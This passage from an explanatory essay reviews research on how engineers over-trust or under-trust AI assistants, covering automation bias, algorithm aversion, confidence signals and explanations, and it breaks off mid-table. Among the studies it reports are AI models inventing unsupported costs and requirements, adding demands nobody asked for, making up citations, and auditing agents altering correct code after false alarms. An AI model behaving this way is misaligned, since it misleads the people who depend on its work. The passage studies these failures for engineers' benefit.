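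Having to enter the right value led participants to accept more of the wrong figures (over-reliance), as the researchers had predicted, but also to reject fewer of the correct ones (under-reliance). Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as age and attitudes to AI. The result would be a bad one for a hoist beam, where accepting a wrong figure is worse than rejecting a correct one.

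Beck and colleagues suggest that one group could judge the outputs while another corrects the ones they reject. This would be cumbersome in a team of three, but Ruth could still apply the idea by marking all the faulty changes in a batch before repairing any of them, so that the thought of the repair is less likely to affect her judgment.

The experiment also tested whether first impressions matter. The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to how people judged the remaining seven. The result is weak evidence against the story about Ines, in which a run of correct outputs leads to less checking, because three outputs make a very short run and the whole task took only minutes. Beck and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people relied more on a system, and made more errors, when they saw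 its strengths before its weaknesses.

Inattention can't explain all the errors that got through. Participants caught 82% of the figures with misspelled or invented digits and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke the rules for which emissions to count, although those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. Only 21% accepted one particular correct figure, because recognising it as correct required knowledge of two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. Many participants probably looked carefully but didn't know enough to judge the figures. An engineer who reviews AI output outside her own field could have the same problem, and telling her to pay attention would not help much.

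Participants spent about as long on wrong figures (54 seconds on average) as on correct ones (55 seconds). After the researchers controlled for other characteristics, participants who spent longer on the whole task accepted fewer wrong figures but also rejected more correct ones.

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about their attitude to AI. The sceptics among them accepted fewer wrong figures and were more accurate overall, and the researchers describe attitude as the strongest predictor of performance. This doesn't show that sceptics make the best reviewers, because the task favoured people who were inclined to reject figures. Four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so rejecting everything would have scored 57% and accepting everything 43%. The sceptics also rejected more of the correct figures, and with an assistant that is right 95% of the time,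 the same readiness to reject would mostly affect correct outputs.

The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many of the mistakes people would have made on their own.

### Experienced developers and insecure code

Most of the people in these experiments were students, pilots or crowdworkers, with no prior stake in the material. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied professionals on their own work. In a trial published in July 2025, 16 experienced developers worked through 246 real tasks in open-source projects that they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed AI had cut their time by 20%, but tasks took them 19% longer when they could use it.

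On a task that would take an hour without AI, a developer would thus think she had finished in 48 minutes when she had needed about 71. The trial did not measure how many wrong outputs the developers accepted, so it is only indirect evidence about over-reliance. But it shows that people who know their code well can use an assistant for weeks and still be wrong about whether it saves time. This mistake is hard to correct because nobody in ordinary work sees how long the same task would have taken without AI.

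The slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025. In February 2026, METR reported on a follow-up in which developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. METR warned that its sample was no longer reliable, because some developers declined to take part, or held back certain tasks, if they might have to work without AI. This probably removed tasks on which AI helps most. Developers who now believe that AI saves them time are therefore more likely to be right than those in the first trial, but their belief is still poor evidence that it does.

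Security flaws are harder for engineers to judge, because insecure code often works well in normal use. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava, Kumar and Boneh, 2023), 47 people solved security-related programming tasks with or without an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Among them, those who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts wrote code with fewer security flaws.

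*Lost at C*, a similar experiment from the same period, found a smaller effect. Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students write a shopping-list program in C, and those with an assistant introduced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than those without. The two studies set different tasks, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they make it hard to put one number on the effect. Khati and colleagues summarise other work from these years in which developers often failed to recognise insecure suggestions and gave subtler flaws too little scrutiny.

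These results don't show how secure a 2026 assistant's code is, because Codex was an early model and its successors write much better code. The false confidence that Perry and her co-authors found could well persist with newer models, because a developer who accepts a hidden security flaw still sees a program that works. If flaws become rarer, she will also come across fewer of them by chance and have less reason to look for them.

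### When engineers can no longer check

Ines can check the assistant's stresses, even when she doesn't, but some engineers lose that ability as they work. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026) followed 43 senior software engineering students at the University of Victoria through a one-semester team project. Teams of four or five designed and built a web application, then had to extend and rework it. The course encouraged them to use AI throughout. The researchers ran three surveys and four focus groups.

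Many of the students described the same gradual loss of control. They first let the AI make design decisions, often because they didn't know the technologies involved. The AI then wrote code based on those decisions, and the students could not judge the code because they had not worked out the design themselves. When something broke, they were stuck, and the only practical way forward seemed to be to ask the AI again. Each request added more code they did not understand. They said they felt ashamed, frustrated and disconnected from their work, which the researchers think gave them even less reason to regain control.

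According to Cassee and colleagues, unfamiliar technology, deadlines they could not control, and the expectation that they would use AI pushed students in this direction. Junior engineers in industry often face all three pressures. The second half of the project also resembles industrial work more closely than most student exercises do, because the teams had to work with the consequences of their earlier decisions. A student who hands in an AI-written exercise and moves on never finds out whether she could have maintained it.

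This is a different problem from complacency, though complacency can lead to it. If Ines goes back to recomputing every stress tomorrow, she will catch most of the errors. A student who doesn't understand the program can't check it as well, however carefully she reads, until she has learned how it works. Working code may also hide the problem from a manager who looks only at finished tasks. Cassee and colleagues describe an experiment by Anderson and others in which ten advanced students had three hours to change an unfamiliar program, half of them with ChatGPT. Students who only partly understood the program could finish a task with ChatGPT that comparable students without it did not.

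Some of the Victoria students kept or regained their judgment. They already knew the technology or set out to learn it, and they changed how they worked with the AI by having it work in small steps they could test, editing its plans before it wrote any code, and asking it to explain what it had written. More relaxed deadlines and a lecture and lab on working with AI helped some of them do this. An explanation from the same AI is a doubtful check on its code, but it may at least show a student which parts she doesn't understand.

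The study can't show how common the slide is, because it relied on students' accounts of themselves, had no comparison group without AI, and didn't count accepted errors. It did reveal a practical difficulty in measuring the slide, since the researchers' standard fixed-answer survey questions missed it. They learned of it only from what students wrote and said in their own words.

### Whether skipping a check is a mistake

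An engineer could reasonably defend skipping some checks on the grounds that checking takes time, most outputs are correct, and nobody can verify everything. Ibrahim and colleagues describe models in which people decide whether to rely on an AI by weighing how likely it is to be right, how likely they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. When a task demands more time or thought than a person has, accepting the output unchecked may be the best they can do. On this view, an engineer can follow a sensible policy and still accept some wrong outputs.

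Studies of explainable AI, meaning systems that give reasons for their outputs, offer some support for this. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine such studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers on Amazon's crowdwork platform, who had no stake in the task and good reason to finish quickly. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work, and three further studies with experts and realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias than the rest. The survey concludes that a lack of incentive to review the AI properly may explain much of the bias in earlier experiments.

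The survey's counts warrant some caution because it reports nine positive studies but sorts them into groups of five, two and three, which add up to ten. Most of the positive studies also asked people to predict future events, a difficult task that may itself increase automation bias. Still, the pattern is a good reason not to apply crowdworkers' error rates directly to Ines, who will be accountable for the hoist.

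A simple test of the time-saving explanation is to reward accuracy and see whether people check more. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%, and it made no meaningful difference. This is only weak evidence for bias, because the bonus was small and few people could expect to win it. Participants may also have been trying their best already, in which case their accuracy was limited by what they knew.

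The flight-simulator students' behavior is harder to explain as an attempt to save time. They knew that the gauges on the same screen as the aid's messages were accurate, yet they usually followed the aid's wrong directives, and their tracking was no better and their workload no lower. The pilots' false memories also fit poorly with a deliberate decision to skip a check, since someone who had decided not to look would presumably remember not looking. And METR's developers could not have accurately weighed time against risk, because they misjudged the time.

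A team could better separate the two explanations by planting errors. Some outputs would appear beside an independent estimate, so that Ines sees the assistant's 71 MPa next to a figure of about 140 and can compare them in a second or two. If she then catches nearly every error, she was probably skipping checks earlier to save time, and making checks quicker should help. If she still accepts many of the wrong figures, the time it takes to check can't be the main reason.

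The organiser could also tell one group of engineers that their outputs will go into a throwaway prototype and another group that theirs will go into the finished hoist. Engineers who skip checks to save time should check much more in the second group, provided they know how often the assistant is wrong. The organiser would have to test that by asking each engineer to estimate the error rate and comparing the estimate with the true rate.

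The two explanations can both be true of the same person. Ines might have had good reasons at first to check one figure in five, based on what she had seen of the assistant. If a model update then doubles the assistant's error rate, one in five may be far too few, but she will see only about a fifth of the errors that would show her this. She may keep saving time in a way that made sense last month, and so accept errors without being lazy or blindly trusting the machine.

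## Why engineers reject or recheck correct outputs

Suppose a colleague notices that the assistant's beam stress is wrong before the team orders any steel. Ines has now seen the assistant fail on a simple beam, so she recomputes every figure it gives her for the next month, though 95% of them are correct.

One mistake is weaker evidence against the assistant than it feels. An assistant that is right 95% of the time has about a 38% chance of making exactly one mistake in 20 outputs, while one that is right 80% of the time has about a 6% chance. If Ines has seen one mistake in 20 outputs, that result is about 6.5 times as likely with the better assistant. The mistake is some evidence that the assistant is less reliable on beams with a central load, so she could sensibly check those outputs more often and treat the rest as before.

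### Seeing the assistant make a mistake

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which people bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. In the first, 361 participants used application data to predict how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. Some participants first saw the model's forecasts for 15 students alongside the true results. Others saw only their own forecasts, both sets or neither. All participants then chose whether a bonus of up to $10 would depend on the model's forecasts or their own.

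The model beat the humans in all five studies, but people who had seen its forecasts were less likely to bet on it. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, this was true even of people who had watched the model do better than the human. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered people's confidence in it, but seeing the humans' larger mistakes did not consistently lower confidence in the humans.

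Participants in these studies saw many errors, so the results don't show that one error outweighs a long run of successes. In the first study, the model's forecasts were off by about 23 percentile points on average and came within five points less than a fifth of the time. Participants may have reasonably concluded that the model was poor without realising that their own forecasts were worse. They also had to choose one forecaster for all ten paid forecasts, whereas Ines can accept one figure and recompute the next. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a follow-up by the same researchers, examines whether letting people modify a model's forecasts reduces the aversion. Engineers can usually do this already, so their aversion may lead to extra checking more than to refusal to use the tool.

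Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of a single mistake more directly in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*. They recruited 364 people online to play either a military operator or a social media moderator and judge an AI's labels for 14 images. Most participants saw one wrong label, always a false alarm, and learned the right answer straight afterwards. The researchers varied how serious the mistake was and when it came. At the end, participants rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5.

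| When the mistake came | Severe mistake | Minor mistake |
|---|---|---|
| First image | 2.98 | 3.24 |
| Random position | 3.05 | 3.27 |
| Last image | 2.72 | 3.30 |
| No mistake | 3.40 | 3.26 |

Minor mistakes made almost no difference, but a severe mistake on the last image lowered the AI's score by 0.68 points. One participant wrote that the AI "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." The two groups that saw no mistakes differed by 0.14 points, which gives a rough idea of how much these averages vary by chance.

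Freel and colleagues emphasise that late, severe mistakes significantly reduced trust in the military role but not in the social media role. This is weak evidence that the stakes matter, because they tested whether the two patterns differed and found no difference. Other research on the timing of mistakes conflicts. Freel and colleagues cite one robot study in which late mistakes reduced trust most and another in which early, severe mistakes did.

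The experiment measured trust but not reliance, and a trust rating of 2.72 might be too low or about right for a classifier that raises a serious false alarm once in 14 images. Participants gave their ratings immediately after the last image and might have given higher ones later. Similarly, a manager who surveys the hoist team on the afternoon of a bad failure may get a lower figure than she would a week later.

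### Ignoring warnings after false alarms

Engineers can also lose trust in an assistant that warns them about problems that don't exist. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse in *Humans and Automation*. Even a fairly accurate tool can produce many false alarms if real problems are rare.

Imagine that Ruth's assistant reviews 1,000 code changes, 20 of which contain a serious fault. It flags 18 of the 20, but also flags 98 of the 980 sound changes, so only 18 of its 116 warnings are correct. If Ruth learns to dismiss the warnings because most are false, she will also dismiss the 18 correct ones.

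Whether Ruth is wrong to dismiss the warnings depends on how long a missed fault takes to repair. At ten minutes per warning, she would need about 19 hours to look into all 116. If each missed fault takes 20 hours to repair later, checking is well worth the time, because it would save her 360 hours. If each takes only half an hour, she would spend 19 hours to save nine. She might do better to find out which kinds of warning are usually right and read only those.

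False alarms can also lead people or other AI systems to change correct code. Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, had AI agents write new versions of ten Linux command-line utilities and had separate agents audit the results. Several audits reported problems that did not exist. For example, an auditing agent concluded that the text-search program grep should reject a negative limit on the number of matching lines, although the manual says that a negative value means no limit. An agent changed the correct code, and the change was reversed after the next audit.

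### Confidence in one's own work

An engineer may know that an assistant is right 95% of the time and still redo its calculations because she thinks she is right 99% of the time. If she is actually right only 93% of the time, her own results will contain more errors than the ones she discarded. Engineers can therefore rely too little on an assistant even when they judge its accuracy correctly, because they overestimate their own.

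Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, studied operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant that they could run by hand or through three automatic controllers. The operators repeatedly rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in running the plant by hand. A model combining these ratings with each operator's individual bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much they used the controllers. The biases, which matched the operators' general attitudes to automation, explain some of that variation. Operators also monitored the automation more often when they didn't trust it, which is similar to an engineer rechecking an assistant's work.

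Operators' confidence in manual control may be hard to reduce. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992), very few operators switched to automatic control when disturbances made it harder to run the plant by hand. Operators kept manual control even when it led to a catastrophic failure, but they did switch to manual when faults made automatic control impossible.

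Lee's ratings show that self-confidence and use were related, but a payment experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues gives better evidence that self-confidence affects the choice. In their second study, they randomly assigned some participants an easier target, which paid for forecasts within 20 percentile points of the truth. The others had to come within five points or minimise their average error. Participants with the easier target were more confident in their own forecasts (3.20 out of 5, against 2.67) but not significantly more confident in the model's, and they were less likely to bet on the model. Engineers might likewise reject help most often on routine work, where they feel most confident and the assistant may also perform best.

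Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, examined how both kinds of confidence develop and affect whether people take an AI's advice. Their work suggests self-confidence may matter more than confidence in the AI. Chong, Cagan and colleagues continued this research in 2023 with engineering designers, whose confidence in themselves and in their AI advisers changed with feedback.

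Drawing on research into design decisions, Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025) add in *Trust at Your Own Peril* that designers' self-confidence also affects whom they blame for errors. If an engineer hears only that a beam design failed, she could blame the assistant for her own wrong support conditions and reject its next correct result, or blame herself for the assistant's mistake and rely on it more. A reviewer who tells her where the error came from would help her decide whether to adjust her confidence in herself or in the assistant.

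Avoiding the assistant may make an engineer more confident in herself without giving her any evidence that she is better. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 members of the US public to plan events such as a work retreat, with optional advice from GPT-4. People who asked for advice tended to have less confidence in themselves and more in the AI. Those who declined it became more confident in themselves afterwards, though they had not seen the advice.

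In a second study, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive AI advice or not. The advice raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. However, the researchers had removed a key step from each AI plan, and people who used the advice often didn't notice it was missing. Making engineers look at more AI output might therefore reduce under-trust, but it could also create over-trust.

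Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the confidence the AI expressed. The effect was smaller when people immediately learned whether each decision was correct.

### Opinions formed on older models

Ruth expects 45% of the assistant's code changes to be correct, but 65% are. Her estimate may have been right a year ago. If she reviewed 200 changes from the old model, of which 90 were correct, and has since reviewed 60 from the new one, of which 39 were correct, the combined success rate is just under 50%. She won't see the new model's 65% rate unless she keeps its results separate.

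If Ruth rechecked every change, she would at least see that the assistant has improved. If she rejects its changes unread, she gets no new evidence and can keep her old opinion indefinitely. People who over-trust an assistant have the reverse problem, because they check too little to find the errors that would make them check more.

Some evidence suggests that developers' opinions of AI tools lag behind improvements in the tools. Distrust of the tools' accuracy rose between Stack Overflow's 2024 and 2025 surveys, while developers in METR's studies were slower with early-2025 tools but apparently faster in a later follow-up. But the follow-up estimate is uncertain and measures speed rather than accuracy, and distrust rose before much of the apparent improvement. Distrust may also have risen because developers started using AI for harder work. A survey could better test whether opinions lag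 by asking developers which model they based their opinion on and when they last used it.

Evidence about AI-written code also goes out of date. Shafique and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Pearce and others in which about 40% of the code suggested by GitHub Copilot contained vulnerabilities. Their own study, published in September 2026, used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code with the Opus 4.8 model. Agents worked from each utility's documentation, without access to the original program or its source code. They listed its features, then designed, wrote and repeatedly audited a new program.

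The researchers then used fuzz testing, which feeds a program many random or altered inputs and records whether it crashes or hangs. They tested the standard, human-written versions the same way and counted the distinct bugs behind the failures.

| Failures in ten utilities | Standard versions | Agent-written versions |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 15 | 2 |
| Hangs | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 19 | 5 |

The agent-written versions had slightly fewer hangs than the standard versions, although the abstract describes the AI-generated code as more likely to hang. Hangs made up a larger share of the agent-written versions' failures, three of five against four of 19. Some of the failures recorded as hangs were very slow calculations. For example, the agent-written version of ptx, which builds an index of words, took more than ten minutes on a 2.6 MB file with no line breaks because its algorithm was inefficient.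 Both crashes in the agent-written programs came from existing libraries that the standard versions also used.

These results give someone who gave up on AI-written code in 2022 good reason to try it again, but they don't show that such code is generally more reliable than human code. Fuzz testing of this kind doesn't detect wrong answers. The agents' version of make, a program that builds other software, passed all their tests and more than 20 audits but at first could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers found out which features were missing by building real software with it, and adding them took about another week. In the agents' version of less, a program for viewing text, eleven options did nothing even though 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed.

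An agent-written program could also avoid a crash by supporting less. The standard version of tnftp, a file-transfer program, crashed on some international characters. The agent-written version did not crash on them, but it silently discarded such characters when users typed them at its prompt.

The ten utilities were also unusually favourable test cases. They had detailed manuals, some had public test suites, and the model may have learned about them in training. Experienced researchers supervised the work and could run the original program to settle unclear points. Ruth has no original to compare her controller code with, and a single change from her assistant won't have gone through 20 audits. Results on other tasks can be much worse. Shafique and colleagues cite a 2026 test in which agents added features to existing programs, and the best agent produced correct and secure code only 23.8%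 of the time.

### Under-trust and justified caution

Rechecking a correct output can be reasonable, because an engineer has to decide whether to check it before she knows it is correct. If 5% of outputs are wrong and look just like the others, she can't recheck only those. Checking 100 outputs at five minutes each takes a little over eight hours, 95% of it spent on correct results. That is still a good use of time if a single accepted error leads to 20 hours of extra work.

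A simple rule is to check when the chance of an error, multiplied by the loss if it gets through, exceeds the time the check takes. This assumes the check would find the error, so a less reliable check has to be quicker to be worth doing.

Suppose the assistant drafts a requirement that the hoist must stop within half a second of someone pressing the emergency button. The figure is correct, but the draft gives no source for it. Tomas, an engineer, spends two hours calculating it from the load, the speed and the brake data, and gets the same answer. About 20% of the assistant's requirement drafts are wrong, and a wrong stopping time could lead to 60 hours of redesign. Accepting the figure unchecked would therefore lead to 12 hours of redesign on average, so Tomas was right to spend two hours checking it.

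His caution also fits what Topcu and colleagues found when they compared AI-written systems engineering documents with an expert's. With careful prompting, the AI produced text that language-processing algorithms couldn't tell from the expert's. On closer reading, the researchers found unsupported numbers, requirements fixed too early and unnecessary detail. They warned that such flaws could be hard to detect.

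Ruth asks the assistant to rename a variable throughout a program, and it does so correctly. Her records list problems with three of the last 300 renames. The compiler caught each one, and she fixed it in about ten minutes, so she spends an average of six seconds on repairs per rename. But she remembers that the assistant once got a brake timer wrong, so she discards the change and spends half an hour doing the work by hand. This is under-trust, because she had good evidence that the change was probably correct and that any error would be quick to fix.

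Tomas and Ruth would both count in the under-reliance rate as redoing a correct output. To tell such cases apart, a team could ask engineers to note, before each long recheck, how likely they think an error is, how much time it would waste and how long the check will take. The team could then compare the estimated chance of an error with the current model's record. If a new model gets only 1% of requirement drafts wrong, Tomas would lose 36 minutes on average by accepting its stopping time unchecked, so a two-hour recheck would no longer be worth it unless he had some reason to doubt that particular figure.

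## Which signs of correctness an engineer can rely on

Tomas knows that 20% of the assistant's requirement drafts are wrong, but not which ones to check. Engineers often look for signs in the output, such as how sure the assistant sounds, how professional the text looks, whether it gives reasons or sources, and whether the code passes its tests. A sign helps only if it appears more often on correct outputs than on wrong ones. The assistant laid out the wrong beam stress of 71 MPa as neatly as it lays out correct ones, so the layout can't help Ines tell whether a result is right.

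### Stated confidence

Confidence calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. If an assistant gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 are right, the gap is 20 percentage points and the assistant is overconfident. To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers group answers by confidence, measure the size of the gap in each group and average the gaps, with more weight for larger groups. Because the average uses only the size of each gap, overconfidence in one group doesn't cancel out underconfidence in another. If the assistant gave another 100 answers at 60% confidence and 65 were right, that gap would be 5 points and the expected calibration error for all 200 answers would be 12.5 points.

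A well-calibrated assistant may still not help an engineer decide which answers to check. Suppose it reports 95% confidence in every beam stress it calculates, and 95% of them are correct. Its calibration is perfect, but the engineer can't use its confidence to tell the wrong stresses from the right ones. Researchers measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

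*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published AUC values and finds that most lie between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions. In an invented example of such a signal, with an AUC of 0.75, the assistant marks each of 1,000 stress values as high or low confidence, and 50 of the values are wrong.

| | Low confidence | High confidence |
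|---|---|---|
| Correct | 190 | 760 |
| Wrong | 35 | 15 |
| Share wrong | 15.6% | 1.9% |

If a check takes five minutes and an accepted error wastes two hours, Ines should check only the low-confidence values, because accepting any other value unchecked wastes an average of 2.3 minutes. If an accepted error wastes 20 hours, that average rises to 23 minutes and she should check everything. The confidence signal therefore helps her decide what to check in minor work but makes no difference for the hoist's main beam.

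These values may not hold for code or calculations. They also mostly describe scores that researchers extract from a model, whereas an engineer usually sees only the model's words. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites work by Xiong and others in which models were often overconfident when they stated their confidence in words, particularly on tasks that needed specialised knowledge. Much engineering work needs such knowledge.

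*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal probabilities with users' estimates of whether the models' answers were correct. In the first experiment, 122 US adults read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. The models' probabilities distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. The users' estimates reached 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than guessing.

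Users also overestimated how often the multiple-choice answers were right. This may be partly because the researchers included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. People used to better answers could overestimate accuracy on such a set and still be about right in everyday use. The choice of questions doesn't explain why users were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. They probably didn't know enough to do so, since most were not experts in the subjects.

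In a second experiment, the researchers had the models begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of their internal probabilities. Users' confidence rose and fell with the certainty expressed. An engineer who takes "I am sure" as a sign of correctness could therefore be responding to a phrase that somebody put in the assistant's instructions.

Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases in which the phrase matched the model's internal probability. In these cases, users' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers were no more accurate. Palod and colleagues cite Zhang and others, who similarly found that displaying confidence scores improved the calibration of trust but not people's decisions. Learning that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much if one has no way to find the right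 one. Ines has a way, so she could benefit more from an honest "I am not sure" than these participants did.

### Fluent and professional wording

Users in the second experiment were also more confident when they saw long explanations than short ones, and more confident with short ones than with only the answer and how sure the model was. The extra text didn't help them spot wrong answers, as their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

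Engineers may be more impressed by text that reads like an expert's. In a study published in 2025, Topcu and colleagues tested such text from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and a version of Claude, all since replaced by newer models. The models wrote 52 passages for Bulldog, an imaginary unmanned ground vehicle that the US Defense Acquisition University uses to teach systems engineering. An algorithm compared the passages with the experts' originals on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the two sets are indistinguishable.

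All three models scored about zero with general prompts and between 0.91 and 0.99 with the most specific ones. The most important change was telling the models how long each passage should be. A score that depends so much on length is poor evidence about the engineering content.

The researchers read the highest-scoring set, which came from Claude, and found three kinds of failure. The table shows examples of two of them.

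| Request | Experts' document | Claude's text |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental attribute | Comply with US environmental regulations and treaties | Operate between −20 and +60 °C, and in sandstorms, rain, snow and fog |
| Maximum cost of one vehicle | $0.6 million | $383 million |
| Maximum cost of owning the fleet | $3,500 million | $25 million |

The temperature limits are an example of premature requirements. The document was supposed to describe what users need, so that engineers could turn those needs into requirements later. In over half of 35 similar passages, Claude wrote requirements with "shall" and gave no basis for them. The vague prompt is partly at fault in this example, since the experts took "environmental" to mean protecting the environment and Claude wrote about the weather. But the limits of −20 and +60 °C would need a source on either reading.

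The costs are unsupported estimates, because the published prompts contain no cost data. A useful response would have pointed out that the figure was missing. Instead, Claude gave one vehicle a higher price than an F-35 fighter jet, using correct defence jargon and specifying the fiscal year.

The third failure is overspecification, or adding demands that nobody asked for. When the researchers requested logistics targets, Claude based them on how many hours the vehicle should run without resupply, which was not in the brief. Such a demand can be harder to notice than an absurd price because it often sounds sensible. If Tomas accepted a similar one for the hoist, the team might spend weeks meeting it.

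This was one case study with one reference document, and the people who looked for failures knew an AI had written the text, so they may have judged it more harshly. The failures may also be rarer with current models. The study is still good evidence that expert-like wording can accompany bad content, because the faults appeared in the text that the algorithm scored as most similar to the experts' work.

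Tomas would do better to check where each number comes from and whether the numbers agree. According to Claude's figures, the whole fleet would cost less to own than a single vehicle costs to buy. Anyone who compared the two passages could see the contradiction without knowing anything about military vehicles.

### When explanations help

An explanation can help an engineer find an error, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested explanations on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations didn't add to this improvement. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

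Palod and colleagues studied several kinds of explanation that current assistants produce. They recruited high-school graduates, in five groups of 25, to judge answers to difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out a long reasoning trace before it answers. Each person judged four correct and four wrong answers and earned $0.25 for each correct judgment.

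| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

The paper's figures only weakly support its conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the full trace accepted as many wrong answers as people who saw only the answer, but they accepted many more correct ones, so they distinguished the two about as well as the two-sided group did. The paper's measure of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong,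 was highest (47.3%) for people who saw only the answer.

The two-sided explanation has the lowest rate of accepted errors, which makes it the most promising for safety-critical work. But each percentage in the table comes from about 100 judgments, so the gap between 54.2% and 46.9% is only about seven judgments and could easily be due to chance. The apparent benefits of the other explanations are uncertain for the same reason.

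Ines should not treat the feeling that she has understood an answer as a check that it is correct. When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% accepted and 67% judged correctly when they found it unhelpful.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a reason why explanations often fail to reduce over-reliance. If following an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people have little reason to use it. In some earlier experiments, participants answered questions about a passage, and reading the AI's explanation was about as much work as reading the passage. The researchers predicted that explanations would reduce over-reliance if they made checking the AI's answer much easier than doing the task alone.

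In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers as often with explanations as without, which matches the earlier experiments. In harder mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance, more so when they were easier to follow. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn more for being right.

A bonus had no such effect in the greenhouse-gas experiment by Beck and colleagues, but few people could expect to win it. The tasks also differed. Anyone who makes the effort can check a route through a maze, but checking emissions figures requires knowing the rules.

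The conflicting results on explanations make sense if explanations help only when two conditions are met. Checking with the explanation has to be much easier than doing the work, and the reader has to be able to recognise the error in what the explanation shows. The maze studies directly support the first condition. The second is an inference, but it fits the results on the exam problems, which Palod and colleagues chose because participants could not verify the answers themselves.

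Suppose Ines asks the assistant for the stresses in the hoist's whole frame, which would take her two days to work out by hand. If it replied with ten pages of algebra, she might need a day to follow them, so she would be tempted to skim. If it also included a sketch of the loads and supports it had used, she could compare the sketch with her drawing in a minute and see that the assistant had spread a central load evenly along the beam. A list of the forces at the beam's supports would be just as quick to check, but it wouldn't reveal this error, because each support carries half of the 10 kN either way.

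### Cited sources

A citation can make checking easy in the same way. If the assistant cites a clause of a safety standard for the emergency stop, Tomas can look up that clause instead of searching the whole standard. According to Palod and colleagues, Kim and others found that sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Visible inconsistencies in the AI's explanations also reduced reliance on wrong answers. The experiment used general-knowledge questions, so its results are only a rough guide for questions about technical standards.

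The text of a cited clause is much stronger evidence than the citation itself. Assistants sometimes make up clauses, and an engineer can't tell an invented clause number from a real one without opening the standard. Tomas has to check whether the clause exists, whether it supports the requirement, and whether it applies to a warehouse hoist. The last check may take the longest, because a real clause about passenger lifts could contain the same stopping time as the draft.

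### Highlighted code

A coding assistant could mark the parts of its code that are most likely to be wrong, much as a spell checker underlines words. The obvious method is to mark tokens (words, pieces of words or symbols) to which the model gave a low probability, but a low probability often means only that there were many good choices. For example, a model can name a new variable in dozens of ways, so each name may have a low probability although none is wrong.

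Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared this method with highlighting the tokens that programmers would probably edit. Thirty employees of a large technology company each corrected three short Python programs written by OpenAI's Codex model, spending up to ten minutes on each. They corrected one program with each kind of highlighting and one with none.

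| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
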